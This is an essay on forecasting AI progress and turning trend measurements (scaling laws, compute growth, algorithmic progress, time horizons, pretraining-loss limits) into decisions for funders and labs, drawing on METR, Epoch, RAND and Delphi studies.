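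Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's judgment about whether it has crossed its own limit. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. After seeing the private report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. A limit on pretraining loss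 would need outside checks for the same reason.

Delays in disclosure can also make forecasts less accurate. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the public did not learn of this until November. At METR's fitted rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in those nine months, more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A forecaster with only public data would have kept using the old rate throughout that period.

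Both companies have a real reason for secrecy, since data that help safety researchers plan can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged this risk and published anyway, because shared safety measures seemed more urgent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three figures that reveal less about its methods: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators' judgment, but independent teams that saw the same evidence could at least show them where experts disagree.

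## What the cases share and what a forecasting paper must add

The eight cases used very different measurements, but people had similar difficulties turning them into advice. In the table, a choice is "in the model" if the formula or forecast gives a separate result for each option a decision-maker could pick.

| Case | Measurement | Choice in the model? | Advice | Missing premise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
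| Moore's law and chip roadmaps | Components per chip, feature size | Not in the curve, partly in the roadmap | Start early on requirements with no known solution | That each new generation was worth its cost | Engineers came within 15% of a target set 12 years earlier |
| Growth of training compute | Compute of the largest training runs | No | Choose methods that use more compute, or methods that need less | What the alternatives would achieve, and for whom | Each was right for some budgets |
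| Scaling laws | Loss at different model sizes and amounts of data | Yes | Favour size (2020), then balance size and data (2022) | How much people would use the model | The 2020 split was wrong and the 2022 split held up, but many developers now train smaller models for longer |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute needed for a fixed loss | No | Work on methods, data or large-scale tests | What one more researcher or experiment would add | Unsettled, as each new breakdown changed the advice |
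| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks AI can complete | No | Hand more work to AI, build longer tests | How results carry over to real work | Useful for designing tests, uncertain for planning research |
| Dates for advanced AI | Surveys, judgment, compute models | No | Prefer safety work that pays off soon | Lead times and the value of each project | Mostly unknown |
| Effects of safeguards and experiments | Forecast risks and test scores | Yes | Adopt safeguards, run the most promising ideas | That the forecast difference is causal | Forecasts of experiments beat guessing, those of safeguards remain untested |
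| Limit on pretraining loss | Loss on OpenAI's code | No | Pause at an agreed loss | What a given loss means for danger, and when it is safe to resume | Too early to tell |

A model that includes the choice can still give wrong advice, as the 2020 split between model size and data showed. But such a specific rule is easy to test, and Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla. Nobody can test the advice to "invest in algorithms" as directly, because a rate of algorithmic progress doesn't predict what any particular investment will achieve.

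Scaling laws also had the advantage that a single company could make the decision and see the result within months, while someone choosing between safety agendas may wait years. The eight cases are well-known ones, not a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The missing premise was most often about marginal value, as in the cases of training compute, algorithmic progress and forecast dates. The cases of time horizons and pretraining loss had a bigger gap, which was the lack of a premise about what the number means outside the test. The roadmap and the scaling laws were weakest in their choice of objective, because each left out an important cost.

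### What forecasters thought their field lacked

Forecasters recognised some of these gaps years ago. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts what research on AI forecasting should prioritise. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and respond again. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government.

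In the first round, participants answered four open questions, including which problems researchers should work on and which methods they should use. The organisers merged the answers into two lists and invited anonymous discussion, which produced only two minor comments. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The table shows the four questions they considered most important and two others.

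| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can researchers best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How can forecasts inform decision-makers and lead to suitable action? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions and targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and effective? | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
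| What impact does language processing have on AI capabilities? | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The order of the top three is not reliable. Each average comes from 8 to 11 scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its standard error is 0.2 to 0.3, which is larger than the differences between the three averages. Five of the 15 participants had never published on AI forecasting, and all five were helping to develop forecasting platforms. A group with more academics might have cared less about practical use.

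The low score for language processing is a reason to be careful about using such rankings to choose research. The study came out the same year as GPT-3, and language models went on to dominate AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't make a question unimportant, and note that broad questions tended to score higher than specific ones.

Participants rated extrapolation as fairly important (4.07) and very feasible (4.4). Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and also tracks something decision-makers care about.

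### What to add to a trend

Sarma and colleagues took up the same problem in their 2026 report for RAND, a policy research organisation. Three of its eight recommendations are about using forecasts, and five are about improving them. The report is not a systematic review, and language models wrote most of the text while researchers directed and checked the work. Its advice on conditional questions, triggers, independent testing and robust plans covers much of what the eight cases lacked.

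A forecasting paper should name a decision and its options, because these determine what to forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A laboratory planning safety research probably needs the first date, while a government planning its pension system may care more about the second. Funders and laboratories know their own options, budgets and deadlines, so forecasters can ask them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest asking executives and policy staff which past forecasts would have helped them most.

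The paper also needs to break the trend down into causes that someone can change. A funder can pay for salaries, experiments or training text, but not for "algorithmic progress" itself. Estimating how much each contributes requires yearly spending figures for each and a record of failed attempts. AI companies hold most of this information and publish very little of it. Public contests and repeated experiments can supply some of it, though usually for much smaller models.

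It is harder to tie the measurement to an outcome that matters. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and investment the most robust signals about AI timelines, and specific dates and economic forecasts the least robust. The most dependable data are therefore about what goes into AI, while most planners care about its effects. Employers and AI companies could measure these effects, but asking their staff is not enough. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

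Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help someone judge whether a particular action would make it less likely. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a capability trend would differ under another investment plan.

The best evidence on a policy's effect comes from randomised trials, but decision-makers often have none. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, points out that AI forecasts are then useful even if they are only better than human ones. Vivalt's findings also suggest that fuller descriptions of a study may improve the forecasts. A paper that asks forecasters about a new research programme should therefore describe its staff, budget and duration in detail.

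Forecasters who know how long a project takes can use a trend to work out when it should start. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and people will need it when AI reaches a time horizon of 1,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in that year, so work has to start by the time it reaches 100 hours. If it doubles every seven months, work can wait until about 300 hours. Reaching that horizon can then be the trigger for starting work, provided someone can measure it. In May 2026, METR could not yet reliably measure horizons that long. Funders may already have plenty of data on lead times, because their grant files usually contain planned and actual completion dates.

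Sarma and colleagues want planners to set triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They would match the trigger to the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI has shown it can do, even before its release. Help for displaced workers can respond to observed effects on jobs, but governments have to set up the programmes years in advance.

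They also warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a strategic response. AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but none of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people disagree about what crossing them means. This is a good argument against rigid rules, but the same history could support firmer commitments, since a threshold is unlikely to change policy if nobody has agreed what to do when AI crosses it. It is fairly easy to agree on a trigger for a review, but a trigger for a halt, as in Pachocki's proposal, requires companies to decide in advance what they will give up.

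Once forecasters have written down the options and their payoffs, they can calculate the break-even point, which is the estimate at which the choice changes. In the example of the two safety projects, it was a median forecast of 18 months. The calculation needs no new data, only the decision-maker's view of what each result is worth.

Break-even points also help to test whether an investment is what Sarma and colleagues call robust, meaning worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different approach. An investment passes if every credible estimate falls on the same side of its break-even point. Their examples include ways to track capabilities and experts who can evaluate AI systems. However, robustness doesn't help a funder rank ten such options when there is only enough money for two. Sarma and colleagues accept that most of their research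 priorities will not matter if the shortest timelines are right, so those priorities fail the test if such timelines count as credible.

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon. Early preparation leaves a country with useful expertise even if advanced AI takes decades. But planners could use the same argument to justify almost any precaution, and premature rules may favour large companies over start-ups. A break-even calculation would at least show how likely an early date has to be for a particular precaution to be worthwhile.

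Finally, readers need a scored record of the forecaster's earlier predictions. Sarma and colleagues describe an exercise that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. A record like this can show whose forecasts to trust and in which direction to correct them. Forecasting platforms hold many such records, and authors can score their own old predictions.

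Most influential forecasting models are each the work of one small team, so outsiders should test them too. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to rebuild these models, vary the main assumptions and look for conditions under which they fail, starting with Cotra's biological anchors. To do this, researchers need the code and the reasons for each parameter value, which the original authors have.

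### Applying the list to the eight-month halving

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves about every eight months. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and wants university groups to be able to train good models cheaply. It can pay for more researchers, more computing time for experiments or better public datasets, or it can keep the money and pay for training later.

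The published rate helps with the last option. If it holds, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost about $440,000 in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. The 95% interval in one version of the paper, roughly 5 to 14 months, puts that future cost between $68,000 and $1.7 million. The 90% interval in another version, 2 to 22 months, puts it between $38 and $3.2 million, which is too wide a range to plan with.

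For the other options, Ho and colleagues would need a breakdown that their data can't provide. Their formula has two rates of progress, one for parameters and one for data, and neither is statistically significant. A higher estimate for one goes with a lower estimate for the other, so only their combined effect is reasonably clear. The formula also can't isolate the effect of better datasets, one of the foundation's options.

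The paper attributes 60–95% of past gains to more compute and data, and 5–40% to algorithms. It calculates these shares with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Like other measures of past contributions, these averages don't show what another million dollars would buy.

To estimate that, the authors would have to relate progress to effort. One simple formula is

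g = k × R^r × X^x

where g is the yearly rate of progress, R is spending on researchers, X is spending on compute for experiments, and k, r and x are constants to estimate. Another dollar for researchers raises g by rg/R, and another dollar for experiments raises it by xg/X. Researchers are therefore the better investment if

r/R > x/X

The rate g appears on both sides and cancels out. The eight-month halving, the paper's main result, therefore makes no difference to this choice.

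Suppose the field spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $8 billion on compute for experiments, with r = 0.3 and x = 0.5. Then r/R is 0.15 per billion dollars and x/X is about 0.06, so another dollar for researchers achieves 2.4 times as much as another dollar for compute. The two would achieve the same amount if r were 0.125. If a better study found that r was 0.1, the foundation should pay for experiments instead.

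Even then, an extra $10 million for researchers would speed up a year's progress by only 0.15%. A foundation that counts only its own grantees' savings should probably wait and use methods that others develop. One that also counts other developers' savings might still find the research worth funding.

The values of r and x are unknown. AI companies have the spending figures, but even with these, r and x would be hard to estimate because spending on researchers and compute has probably risen together. The foundation could get cleaner evidence by randomly giving some groups extra staff and others extra computing time, then comparing what they achieve. It could include a third set of groups that work on data.

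A forecasting paper would also have to state the scale at which its rate applies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law. They conclude that developers with large computing budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than developers with small budgets. University groups train models using well over 10¹⁶ operations but far fewer than the largest runs use, so they need an estimate for their own range.

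The choice of test also matters. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. A foundation that wants models for laboratory work or teaching would need the same analysis using tests of those tasks. Researchers could run that analysis on models that anyone can download.

The paper also lacks a record of forecasts. Its formula explained about 91% of the variation in results for models left out of the fit, but Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time and fitted the formula to the rest, including newer ones, so this result shows how well the formula fills gaps in past data. To test it as a forecast, they could fit it to models released up to 2021 and compare its predictions with the results of models released in 2022 and 2023. They could also publish how long earlier methods took to go from first experiment to wide use,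 which would help the foundation judge whether its grants could produce benefits within three years.

Most of this work lies outside the question Ho and colleagues set out to answer, and others have since done part of it. Gundlach and colleagues studied the effect of scale, and Patel and Han separated the effect of data from that of model design. Neither study estimated what another dollar of research would add.

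### The case for publishing only the measurements

Some researchers might reasonably prefer to measure trends without giving advice, because good data are often useful to people their creators didn't have in mind. Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's record of training compute to project costs, and Gundlach's team tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues. A dataset built around one funder's decision might have been less useful to either team.

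Sempere calls for more systematic data on subjects such as algorithmic improvement, the price of compute and funding for AI safety, which would give forecasters historical frequencies and trends to start from. He also warns that the questions he suggests for informing decisions, such as whether a research agenda will succeed, may be worse forecasting questions. It is much easier to agree on how many parameters a model has than on whether an agenda succeeded.

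Giving advice could also bias the measurements. Trend studies leave a lot of room for judgment, as Ho and colleagues show by comparing about 90 versions of their model. An author who wants governments to buy chips might favour the version in which compute matters most, perhaps without noticing.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of how interests can affect evaluation. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's results. These conflicts were commercial, so they are only indirect evidence about authors who give advice. They also arose in work meant purely to measure performance, so leaving out advice would not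 have prevented them. Publishing the data, and choosing the method of analysis before seeing the results, would be better protection.

The strongest reason to leave strategy to others is that it depends on values as well as facts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and an investor can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, and they decline to say which values should come first. People who are good at measuring AI progress may have no special skill in weighing security against economic growth.

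But strategists can't easily add information that nobody collected. If a laboratory doesn't record its failed experiments, an economist can't reconstruct them ten years later. Before they start, the people who measure a trend therefore need to know which decisions it might inform, even if they never recommend anything. They can also publish a break-even point without taking sides, such as "researchers are the better investment if r is above 0.125", and readers can supply their own estimate of r.

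Not every paper should be expected to include everything on the list. A team that maintains a dataset could record costs and failures, and another team could use those records to compare options. But each team may assume that someone else will make the comparison, which is roughly what happened with algorithmic progress.

Funders could test how useful a forecast is to them by checking whether it changes their decisions. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) examines a similar problem in farming. A forecast's value to farmers in any one year depends on that year's weather, so a single randomised trial can't measure its average value. If the forecaster can identify every decision the forecast affects, checking whether farmers change their decisions is an easier way to detect whether the forecast is useful than comparing their results.

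AI forecasts have a more extreme version of this problem, because AI will develop only once. A funder could test whether a forecast changes its plans by writing down its planned grants before and after reading it. However, the result for farmers assumes well-calibrated forecasts, and a persuasive but wrong forecast would also change a funder's plans. The test would also miss the value of a dataset that changed no grants this year but gave another researcher the evidence for a better study later.
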